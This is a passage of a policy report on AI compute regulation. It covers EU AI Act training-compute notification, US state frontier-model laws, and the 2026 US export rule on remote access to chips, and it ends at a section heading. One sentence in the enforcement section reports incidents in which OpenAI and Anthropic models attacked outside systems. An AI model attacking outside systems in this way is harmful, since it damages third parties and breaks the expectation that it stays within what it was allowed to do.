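The duty falls on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or generate images or video from text. A model that can only do a narrow task, such as transcribing speech, does not count, however much compute it took to train.

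If the cumulative training compute of a general-purpose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning they match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act then classifies the model as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. Its provider must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks.

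The duty applies wherever the company is based. A developer in California or Hangzhou becomes a provider when it first offers the model in the Union, whether as a download, through a chatbot or over a network connection. If the developer has clearly excluded the EU market, but another company builds the model into a product and sells it there, the second company becomes the provider and would have to declare the training compute, even though it has never seen the training logs.

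The Commission will base its enforcement of the Act on the guidelines, so developers have to plan according to them. However, the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### When the two weeks begin

*Article 52* of the Act requires a provider to notify the European Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after the model meets the threshold, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. Under the guidelines, the provider should estimate the total compute before pre-training starts, since a large run requires planning and reserving chips. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the two weeks begin when the provider makes it.

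This is much earlier than under the cancelled American rule, which gave the developer in the earlier example until 15 July to report. If that developer had its estimate ready on 20 April, it would have to notify the Commission by 4 May.

Erben and colleagues had similarly proposed, in their study for the Commission, that developers notify when they commit resources to pre-training. They also asked for more clarity about how certain a developer has to be. The guidelines set a fairly low standard, under which a provider may have to notify once it can reasonably foresee that the model is "reasonably likely" to reach the threshold.

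The notification should give the estimated compute in FLOP to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explain how the developer estimated it, including any approximations. The guidelines do not ask for the cloud provider's name or invoices. Unless the Commission requests these separately, it has only the developer's estimate and explanation, with no other record to check them against.

A provider whose estimate is below the threshold sends the Commission nothing. It should keep monitoring its compute during training and for as long as the model exists, and notify if the total later reaches 10^25. Providers do not file a negative certificate like the one for chemical imports, so the Commission cannot tell whether a provider that has not notified is below the threshold.

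### What goes into the EU total

The guidelines answer many questions that the American draft left open. As a general rule, the provider counts all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The main cases are as follows.

| Work | Counted? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and later refinement | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that stays private, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
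| Training other models whose parameters the developer merged into this one or started from | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |
| Failed experiments and research that only taught the staff something | No |
| Training the larger model from which this one was distilled | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during refinement | No |

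Everything a provider does to develop a model, from the start of the large pre-training run, counts as work on the same model. A provider therefore can't present pre-training and refinement as two runs, each below the threshold. Updates after release also count, so a model that was below 10^25 at release can cross the threshold a year later.

The rule on synthetic data is stricter than the one Erben and colleagues recommended, which would have left out data that a developer can reuse for other models. The rule would count nearly all of the compute used for AlphaGo Zero, because a program that learns from its own games generates private training data. But a developer could reduce its total by publishing the data. If it used 0.3 × 10^25 FLOP to generate text and then put the text online, that compute would no longer count. Competitors could then use the text too, so developers would probably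 not want to publish their best data.

Distillation leaves a wider gap. A developer could train a large model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP and use it to teach a small one with 0.5 × 10^25 FLOP, including the compute for the teaching material. The small model is below the threshold even though it gets much of its ability from the large one. The developer has to notify the large model only if it also places that model on the EU market. The guidelines count internal use as placing on the market when the use is essential for providing a product or service to others, but they do not mention distillation as an example.

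The provider can choose to estimate total compute from the hardware or from the model's architecture. Every operation counts the same regardless of number format, so a provider that trains with 8-bit numbers cannot count fewer operations because those numbers are less precise.

To save memory, developers often throw away intermediate results of the forward pass and calculate them again later. The guidelines also let the provider leave this recomputation out of the declared total. The forward pass accounts for two of the six operations per parameter and token, so repeating all of it would make the total measured on the chips a third higher than the declared one. An inspector who found such a gap would need to ask about recomputation before suspecting that the declaration was false.

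### A run estimated at 0.9 × 10^25

Under the guidelines, providers may estimate compute by any method, as long as the estimate is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. One reason the Commission gives for this margin is that compute is hard to estimate before training ends.

If a provider estimates a run at 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP, the margin allows the true total to be anywhere from 0.63 × 10^25 to 1.17 × 10^25. The top of that range is above the threshold, but the guidelines apply the threshold to the estimate, so the provider does not have to notify yet. The table shows how the margin affects other estimates.

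| Estimate (10^25 FLOP) | Possible true total (10^25 FLOP) | Must the provider notify? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.49 to 0.91 | No |
| 0.9 | 0.63 to 1.17 | Not yet, but it must monitor the run |
| 1.1 | 0.77 to 1.43 | Yes, although the true total may be below the threshold |
| 1.5 | 1.05 to 1.95 | Yes |

The true total could be on either side of the threshold unless the estimate is below about 0.77 × 10^25 or above about 1.43 × 10^25.

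The provider with the estimate of 0.9 × 10^25 could easily pass the threshold by accident. On the 20,000 H100 chips in the earlier example, at 40% utilisation, the planned run would take about 13 days, and another day and a half would bring it to 10^25. If utilisation turned out to be 45%, the run would pass the threshold within the planned time. Refinement that added 12% to the compute would also take it past the threshold. In each case the provider would have two weeks to notify from the moment it knew.

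The margin also gives a provider some choice. Erben and colleagues found that the two counting methods differ by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Suppose one method gives 0.9 × 10^25 and the other 1.26 × 10^25, while the true figure is 1.1 × 10^25. Both estimates are accurate to within 30%, but only the second requires a notification. A provider that wants to avoid the extra duties will prefer the first. The provider is supposed to document its method and assumptions, so the Commission could discover the choice, but only if it requested this information from a company that had not notified it.

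The Act contains no margin of error. If the provider's final logs show 1.1 × 10^25, it knows that the model has met the threshold and must notify, whatever it estimated beforehand. A provider that relied honestly on a permitted estimate would probably have a good defence against a charge of negligence, though no court has decided this. The Commission could remove most of the doubt by asking for a short notice whenever the top of the estimate's range exceeds the threshold, which happens from an estimate of about 0.77 × 10^25. The Commission would then learn which companies are close to the threshold, and the notice need not put their models in the stricter class.

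### Modified models

Many companies take another developer's model and train it further. The Commission normally treats such a company as the provider of a new model if its modification used more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For an original that took 6 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the original is in the systemic-risk class, so is the modified model, and the company that modified it must send its own notification.

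If the modifier does not know the original model's total compute and cannot estimate it, the guidelines use the relevant threshold instead. For an original with systemic risk, the modifier becomes a provider at a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. That is a sixth of the limit that would apply if it knew the original had taken 6 × 10^25 FLOP. For other general-purpose models, the limit is a third of 10^23 FLOP. If the original took 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP, that is one-ninetieth of the limit based on the real figure. Like the default values for carbon, this rule gives the company a reason to obtain the real figure.

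The one-third rule seems to leave a gap just above the threshold. Suppose the original model took 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP and another company added 0.2 × 10^25. The combined model took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in total, but the modification is less than a third of the original, so the second company does not become a provider. The first company does not count compute that others add independently. Apparently neither has to notify. The Commission could still designate the model if it learned of it. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the one-third limit and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

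### Arguing that a model is not among the most advanced

When a provider notifies the Commission, it may also argue that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk, but it bears the burden of proof. It should submit actual or forecast benchmark results, and the Commission strongly advises it to add details such as the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the training techniques. Some of the inputs for recalculating the compute are among these details, so the Commission is better able to check the total declared by a provider that contests the classification than by one that accepts it.

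The Commission considers both the model's capabilities and how far its compute exceeds the threshold, so a weak model at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP has a better case than one at 6 × 10^25. It compares the model with the most advanced models at the time of notification, so the argument should become easier to make for a model of a given size as the leading models improve. Safety measures do not help, because the Commission regards a dangerous model with good safeguards as a model with systemic risk whose provider is managing that risk.

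Filing an argument does not suspend any duties. If the Commission rejects the argument, the provider has been subject to the extra obligations since the model met the condition for the stricter class. If the Commission accepts it, the obligations end when the provider is told of the decision. The provider must notify again if the facts change substantially or if the decision turns out to have been based on incorrect or misleading information.

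The Commission can also place a capable model below the 10^25 FLOP threshold in the stricter class on its own initiative, including after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission describes the threshold on its website as "currently under review", so it may change.

### Compute figures that stay on file

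Besides the notification, the Act requires a compute figure in one other place, the technical documentation that providers of general-purpose models must keep. Providers must give this documentation on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. Annex XI lists its contents, which include the computational resources used for training (for example, the number of FLOP), the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. Models released under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the documentation duty if they meet certain conditions and do not present systemic risk.

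The documentation duty applies at a hundredth of the training compute that triggers the notification duty. The provider with the 0.9 × 10^25 estimate sends no notification, but it must have a compute figure on file unless the open-source exemption applies. The AI Office could therefore ask for the total from every developer it suspects of being near the notification threshold, which would give it much of what a negative certificate provides. It could also compare the total with the training time and energy use, and question a developer that declared a small run but very high energy use.

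The figures in the two documents may differ without either being false. For a model without systemic risk, the guidelines define training compute as the work that directly contributes to updating the parameters. When a provider assesses whether it has reached 10^25 FLOP, it must use a wider cumulative count, which includes making private synthetic data. A developer that spent 0.6 × 10^25 FLOP on updating parameters and 0.5 × 10^25 on private data could enter 0.6 × 10^25 under the first definition but must use 1.1 × 10^25 for the threshold. An official who asked for "the training compute" without saying which might get the smaller number and wrongly conclude that the model was below the threshold.

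### Fines and false figures

The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% figure is higher when turnover exceeds €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion would risk a fine of up to €600 million. A start-up would risk up to €15 million, which is about twice Heim and Koessler's estimate of the cost of a 10^25 FLOP training run.

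According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the relevant provisions, fails to comply with a request for information, or has "supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". Because the last phrase is in the same item as requests for information, a lawyer could argue that it applies only to answers to such requests, and not to a false figure in the original notification. This argument would probably not help the provider much, since a notification must contain the information needed to show that the model met the threshold, and a false one breaks that rule.

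A provider can be fined under the AI Act for negligently failing to notify, which makes the Act stricter than the American defence law behind the cancelled reports, though more lenient than the Lacey Act's ban on illegal wood. Failing to notify also doesn't delay the extra duties. They apply from the moment the model met the condition, even if the Commission finds and designates it later, so the provider may already have broken several of them by then.

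### Enforcement since August 2026

Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the AI Office can now request documentation, evaluate models, demand corrections and impose fines. The office can also have a model withdrawn from the market. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* adds that the office has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as lead scientific adviser, and that a panel of 60 independent experts will support its work. The office has also opened channels for complaints, for companies that build on someone else's model, and for whistleblowers. The whistleblower channel may be the most useful for compute, because an employee can reveal a training run that the developer never declared.

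The office sent its first formal requests for information within a month. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One concerned security, independent evaluations and monitoring models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the office. According to Mätzler, the office also asked providers of models with systemic risk about their extra duties.

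In October the Commission was still reviewing replies to its requests. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that Chinese companies were among the recipients, that the Commission did not name the companies, and that a request does not mean it has found a breach. In November it sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had attacked outside systems. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since.

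None of the reported questions concerns training compute, so the notification duty has had no visible test. That may be a sensible order of priorities, since the incidents were real and a wrong FLOP count has not yet hurt anyone. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published this list or the number of notifications it has received, or to have fined any provider of a general-purpose model.

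The Commission is also building its own secure test environments so that it does not have to rely solely on what providers tell it, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). These will show what a model can do, not how much compute it took, though a surprisingly strong model would be a reason to question a provider that had never notified the Commission. Uuk reports that an open letter to EU leaders called for the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims, including those about compute use. Its signatories, who include the computer scientist Stuart Russell and two members of the European Parliament, pointed out that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations.

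### The missing training-data summaries

The best evidence of how developers treat an EU disclosure duty comes from training-data summaries. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to publish a summary of their training content in a format set by the Commission. For models already on the market at that date, providers have until August 2027. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) looked for these summaries and assessed the ones they found.

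In March 2026 the researchers had five summaries. Four passed, including the one for Apertus, a Swiss open-source model, which got top marks throughout, and the one for Microsoft's Phi failed. OpenAI, Google and xAI had published nothing in the required format. If small research teams can produce a good summary, cost is a poor excuse for companies of that size. The researchers suspected that the companies were exploiting the gap between August 2025, when the duty began, and August 2026, when the Commission could first punish anyone for ignoring it.

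The finding does not give a rate of non-compliance for compute, because developers have a much stronger reason to withhold a training-data summary than to withhold a single number from a confidential notification. The summary is public and may help copyright holders sue. The finding does show that some of the richest developers did not fulfil a clear legal duty for at least seven months while they could not be penalised, and the compute notification was equally unenforceable during those months.

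A missing summary is also easy to notice. Blankvoort and colleagues needed only a web browser to check for summaries, and the AI Office could compile its list of more than 30 companies within weeks of getting its powers. But if a developer does not send a compute notification, nobody outside the Commission can tell, and the Commission can tell only if it already has some idea of how large the model is.

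### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications by the developer. Governor Newsom signed the law a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and it omits that bill's duty on operators of computing clusters.

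The developer makes this calculation itself and does not have to send the result to anyone. Before releasing a covered model, it must publish a report on matters such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework, include summaries of their risk assessments in the report, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. None of these documents has to contain the training total, and there is no register of developers.

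The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. The ban on false statements covers statements about catastrophic risks and how the developer manages them. A company that wrongly concludes its model is below the threshold would make no statement about compute. The attorney general would first have to discover the model's size and could then charge the company with failing to publish the documents.

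New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations and, after amendments, closely resembles the Californian law. Its main addition is that large developers must file a statement identifying themselves and their owners with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The register will show which companies consider themselves covered, but not how much compute they used or how they counted it.

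| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Must the developer send its total to an authority? | Yes | No | No |
| Register | Public list of models, kept by the Commission | None | Large developers file a statement |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

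A single Californian penalty would be about 1.4% of the cost of a $70 million training run. The EU's fine is a more serious threat to a large company, and the customs-style penalties discussed earlier would be too.

Developers that sell in both the EU and the US could arrive at different compute totals for the same model. The EU expressly counts the compute used to produce private synthetic data, whereas California's definition mentions training and modification but not data generation. A developer might honestly count 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP under the EU rules and 9 × 10^25 under California's. The EU notification would still be valuable evidence for a state attorney general who suspected a false count. The Commission has to keep this information confidential, so the states would need an agreement with it, or a clause in their own laws requiring developers to send them a copy.

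### Audits in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315 goes further on outside checks, with annual audits from 2028. An annual audit does not in itself test the compute count, and neither would the audit in the federal FRONTIER Act. To test the count, the audit's terms have to cover it, and the auditor needs the training logs and, where the developer rents its chips, the provider's invoices.

When a law requires audits only from companies above a compute threshold, a company that calculates its own total as below the threshold never hires an auditor. The audits therefore cover only developers that already accept the law applies to them, for which the exact total matters little, and miss a developer that claims 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold. A better rule would start audits lower, for example at half the threshold, and limit them for those smaller developers to checking the compute total.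 An auditor with the logs could probably do that in a few days.

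## The US rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips

Since 19 November 2026, companies that sell or operate advanced American AI chips outside the United States have had to know how much computing capacity Chinese companies rent. The duty comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, which binds companies at once although the Bureau is still accepting comments and may revise it. The rule requires a licence above a certain amount of capacity, so a data centre must measure what it provides to its customers to tell whether it needs one. It does not require anyone to declare a training run.

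### From buying chips to renting them

In 2023 the Bureau began requiring a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in China or certain other countries. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that the Bureau confirmed in May 2026 guidance that the requirement covers such companies' subsidiaries anywhere in the world.

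Chinese companies could still rent the chips, and A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that they did so through data centres in third countries, including some in Southeast Asia. According to the National Law Review (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to rank regularly among the top ten importers of AI chips, partly because of rentals and partly because smugglers probably moved chips on to China. The Bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the new rule aims to stop companies from getting around the existing restrictions in this way.

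### When a licence is needed

The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips, or servers that contain them, to a foreign data centre if the sender knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to companies from the listed countries. Total processing performance (TPP) is the Bureau's measure of a chip's speed, and aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips. The list consists of Macau and 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of these places. The Bureau decides applications case by case.

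The duty continues after delivery. If a data centre in Thailand buys chips for European customers and later rents them to a Chinese company above the threshold, the Bureau treats the change of use as a new transfer. The operator then needs a licence even though the chips haven't moved. WilmerHale notes that this applies even to an operator that had no part in importing the chips, with no exception for sites abroad run by American companies.

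The rule adds up capacity across linked data centres, so an operator can't stay below the threshold by dividing a cluster among several buildings. Data centres are linked if they are connected physically or digitally so that they share resources and workloads as one. Three buildings with 700 Nvidia H100s each would count as 2,100 chips if the operator ran them together.

The rule also covers a data centre's indirect customers. *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) lists the cases in the Bureau's preamble, in which a direct customer from an unrestricted country trains models for a Chinese company, takes part in training them, or merely provides models to one. If a Singaporean start-up rents 1,000 H100s and sells a chatbot service to a company in Shenzhen, the data centre it rents from could therefore need a licence.

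The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because their chips have not been exported. A Chinese company could rent the same 1,000 chips in Virginia without triggering it. The cloud proposal of January 2024, which has not been adopted, would have covered a large training run there.

### 12 million TPP in chips and in FLOP

TPP multiplies a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it works on. For the H100 this gives the same result in both common formats:

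989.5 × 16 bits = 1,979 × 8 bits ≈ 15,832 TPP

The threshold of 12 million TPP therefore doesn't depend on the number format, unlike the one in the cancelled American cluster reports. It takes 758 H100s to exceed it. The National Law Review calculates that 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s would also exceed it, as would five full racks of them.

The threshold of 12 million TPP is a small capacity by the standards of AI training. At 16-bit precision, it equals 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation, the chips would perform 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second, or 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP per day. The table shows how long a training run using exactly this capacity would take to reach the European and American thresholds for models.

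| Number format and utilisation | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, 40% | 386 days | 10.6 years |
| 8-bit, 40% | 193 days | 5.3 years |
| 8-bit, 60% | 129 days | 3.5 years |

The new threshold is roughly 130 times lower than that of the cancelled rule, which would have applied to clusters of about 101,000 H100s at 16-bit speed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide but allowed each customer 26.9 million TPP a year without one. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and the November 2026 rule formally rescinds it.

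### Capacity and training runs

A capacity threshold limits how fast a customer can compute, while a training-run threshold applies to the total computation, so the two apply to different companies. A company that rents 10,000 H100s for a week immediately has 13 times the permitted capacity, but at 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation it could perform only 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP for a model. A company that rents 700 H100s would stay below the capacity threshold but pass the EU's threshold after about 14 months.

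Capacity is much easier to establish because the operator needs only the type and number of chips, which it knows before the customer starts work. It doesn't have to estimate utilisation or decide whether failed experiments and synthetic data belong in the total. A developer also gains nothing by training on 20,000 H100s at one provider for 90 days and then moving to another, because each provider would see 26 times the permitted capacity.

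Dividing the work between sites is an easier way to avoid the threshold. A company could rent 750 H100s from each of 27 unrelated operators and have 20,250 chips, with no operator above 12 million TPP. Training a single model on all of them would be slow, and connecting the sites closely enough to do it might make them count as linked data centres. But generating synthetic data or answering users' questions requires little traffic between sites, so the company could do a great deal of that work without anyone needing a licence, as long as the sites stayed separate.

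Training a model and serving it to users also count equally towards the 12 million. If the Bureau wanted to know whether a Chinese developer had trained a model above 10^26 FLOP abroad, it could use a record of rented capacity to put an upper limit on the training compute and identify whom to ask.

### Measuring compute by customer

The Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer article concludes that companies will need a reliable way to measure aggregate TPP across all their customers, and advises them to document their method. In practice, an operator needs to record each customer's headquarters and ultimate parent, which chips the customer can use, which sites those chips are at, and whom the customer serves with them.

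The Bureau's new reading of the 2023 rule adds a second measurement. *Controls In The Cloud* (Holland & Knight, 2026) reports that the Bureau now states that chips are exported "for" a Chinese company if that company is the remote user of more than half of a data centre's total compute. The operator therefore has to know each customer's share as well as the data centre's capacity. The table shows how the two tests differ when a Chinese company is the only restricted customer.

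| H100s in the data centre | H100s rented to the Chinese company | Capacity | Share | Licence requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | 9.5 million TPP | 60% | 2023 rule |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 15.8 million TPP | 10% | New rule |
| 10,000 | 600 | 9.5 million TPP | 6% | Neither |

"Total compute" could mean the chips installed or the work done on them. If it means the work, a customer with 40% of the chips could account for more than half of the total by running them constantly while other customers left theirs idle. The operator would then need usage data as well as contracts.

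Under the new rule, operators mostly keep these figures themselves, though they may have to show them to a chip seller or to the Bureau. A plain duty to declare would require operators to send them to the authority. An operator below the threshold normally files nothing, so the Bureau gets no general list of who rents how much. The Bureau also learns nothing about American, European or Japanese customers, who do not count towards the 12 million.

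The licence requirement carries a stronger penalty than most declaration duties. An operator that miscounts may have made an illegal transfer, and it risks losing access to more chips. Although the Bureau can't stop a training run at a border, it can stop the next delivery of hardware to the place where the run would happen.

### When the data centre does not answer

A chip seller could try to avoid the licence requirement by never asking who uses the chips. The rule addresses this in a note on the meaning of knowledge, which requires the seller to obtain information about how the foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in a listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. The seller must be able to give this information to the Bureau.

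If the data centre refuses, or doesn't have enough information, the seller has a red flag. According to the note, as quoted in the National Law Review, the red flag "presumptively provides you with 'knowledge'" that the data centre will exceed the threshold. The seller can resolve the red flag before going ahead, for example by getting ownership records that show the customers are not Chinese. Otherwise it must apply for a licence or give up the sale.

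The US rule is unusual in requiring a chip seller that gets no answer from a data centre to assume that the data centre is above the threshold. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission learns nothing from a developer's silence. The closest parallel to the US rule is the default value for embedded carbon, which makes missing records expensive, but the red flag can stop the transaction altogether.

The rule treats an operator that can't answer the same as one that refuses. This is hard on an honest operator whose contracts don't entitle it to ask about its customers' customers. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that existing contracts may lack the necessary rights and that companies may have to amend them. But if inability were an excuse, operators would have a reason to keep those rights out of their contracts.

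The presumption applies only when information is missing, so a data centre that supplies a plausible but false customer list may raise no red flag. The seller is the first to judge the list and must decide what counts as "sufficient information", even though it has an interest in making the sale. Sellers also ask about customers only when someone buys chips. An operator that already has all the hardware it needs still requires a licence if it begins serving Chinese customers above the threshold, but no seller would be checking its customers at that point.

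A compute law could use the same presumption from a better starting point. The authority would establish from chip sales or cloud invoices that a developer had used at least 23 million H100-hours, enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP under favourable conditions. It would then presume that the developer had trained a model above the threshold unless the developer produced logs showing otherwise. The authority would need reliable evidence of the chips, but not of how the developer used them.

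### Two filings the rule does require

The first exemption covers recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to rank products or posts. Capacity used exclusively for a commercial recommender system needs no licence, but the company relying on the exemption must report the arrangement to the Bureau. WilmerHale notes that the exemption excludes any system that generates new content. A cluster used both to rank videos and to train a chatbot would not qualify.

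The filing resembles a negative certificate for chemicals but is harder to check, because the same chips can run both kinds of system. An outsider would have to examine the jobs to tell which kind the chips were running.

The second filing is monthly. The rule also requires a licence for any shipment of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the Bureau considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved parties, but the rule's official summary includes only the other five countries. Recipients in those five are exempt if they or their ultimate parents are headquartered in the United States and the supplier reports the transactions to the Bureau.

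According to another article in the National Law Review (2026), the supplier must file a report by the first business day of the following month. The report must include the parties, their ultimate parents, the destination, any further end users, the product, its export classification and TPP, the quantity and the date. The reports for November would have been due on 1 December 2026.

Suppliers declare hardware in these reports, but not how it is used. If a supplier reported sending 5,000 H100s to an American cloud company's subsidiary in Malaysia, the Bureau could calculate that they might perform about 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, at 60% utilisation with 8-bit numbers. It could then check a later statement about training against that limit. The supplier files the reports, so the data centre does not control them. But the reports cover only the exempt American recipients in five countries,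 and a report filed in February would not show that a chip was resold in March.

### What operators still cannot tell

The most important open question is whether to add together the chips that separate customers rent. Suppose ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s from one data centre. Each has 1.6 million TPP, far below the threshold, but together they have 15.8 million. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds that the rule does not make clear whether to combine them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) identifies the threshold and the method of aggregation as key subjects for comments to the Bureau.

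The answer also affects how many customers an operator must investigate. If it has to count them together, even a customer with eight chips matters, because those eight could take the total past 12 million. If it can count each company separately, it only has to check customers renting fewer than several hundred chips for common owners. Counting separately would cost less and still catch any single developer with a substantial cluster, but counting together would prevent a company from dividing its rentals among front companies. Until the Bureau decides, a cautious operator will have to count all its customers together.

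A data centre that already provided a "significant volume of compute power" to covered companies must have a licence, not just a pending application, by 17 February 2027 to continue. The rule doesn't define "significant", although WilmerHale thinks the Bureau appears to have the 12 million threshold in mind. If the Bureau means a lower threshold, an operator renting 700 H100s to Chinese customers could need a licence to continue a service that it could start today without one. The comment period ends on 19 January, which leaves the Bureau 29 days to clarify the term before the deadline.

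### Doubts about the Bureau's authority

Lawyers also question whether the Bureau had the power to issue all of the rule. The Bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to cloud computing, which suggests that it thought it needed a new law. The House of Representatives passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it has not become law. The Bureau can reasonably reply that it is restricting what people do with exported chips, which it already regulates. That argument is weaker where the rule in effect requires permission to provide a service on hardware that does not move. The government has relied on an older statute, as it did for the cancelled duty on developers.

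In the preamble, the Bureau also maintains that the 2023 restriction always covered data centres used mainly by Chinese companies, which is harder to defend. It advises companies that broke the restriction to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls the Bureau's claims about earlier deployments "contestable". They also fit poorly with guidance described in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). Until further notice, that guidance did not require genuine data-centre operators to stop using installed chips.

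This could discourage the record-keeping the new rule depends on, because an operator that reconstructs each customer's share of its compute since 2023 may produce evidence against itself. A compute law could avoid the problem by applying its counting rules only to future work, or by giving companies a period to correct old figures without penalty.

The Bureau has also threatened import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the rule appeared amid reports about Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer that American officials reportedly wanted to blacklist. The article adds that the rule came shortly after Malaysia's trade minister announced that data centres would have to disclose chip imports and power use.

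## False statements in the chip trade and Malaysia's planned disclosure law

Chip sellers rely on buyers to tell them who will use the hardware and where. Prosecutors in Singapore and the United States allege that some buyers lied about this to get servers worth billions of dollars. These cases are probably the closest evidence of how truthfully companies make declarations about AI hardware when lying is very profitable.

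### The end-use statement

An end-use statement is a buyer's written statement of who will use controlled goods, where and for what purpose. It can decide whether the sale goes ahead. Before the US rule of November 2026, an American company needed a licence to ship a server with Nvidia H100 chips to China, but not to Malaysia or Singapore. A buyer who wanted the servers for China would probably not have got them by saying so, but could get them by writing "Malaysia".

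In the cases below, the buyers gave their statements to the seller, which wanted the sale. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a paper for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Grunewald and Fist (2025) argue that US law also gives companies a reason to learn no more than they must about where their chips end up. An exporter commits a crime only if it breaks the rules wilfully, and the Bureau of Industry and Security is reportedly reluctant to impose civil penalties without evidence that the company knew. The November rule weakens the incentive to remain ignorant, because a seller whose customer won't answer must now assume the worst.

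An end-use statement is also partly a promise. Chips last for years, and a buyer who answered honestly may later sell them or rent them to someone else. To prove that the statement was a lie, a prosecutor must show what the buyer intended when signing it. A declaration made after training describes compute already used, so the developer's logs can show whether it is true. The EU's notification before training is more like an end-use statement, since a developer could honestly estimate one total and then decide to train for longer.

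Some controlled chips now go to China legally. In January 2026 the Bureau began considering licences for Nvidia's H200 case by case. Exporters must document who will use the chips after the first buyer and disclose anyone expected to use them remotely. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, doubt that anyone can verify such statements inside China, where a buyer can pass the chips on and a shell company can hide the real user.

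### Servers that passed through Singapore

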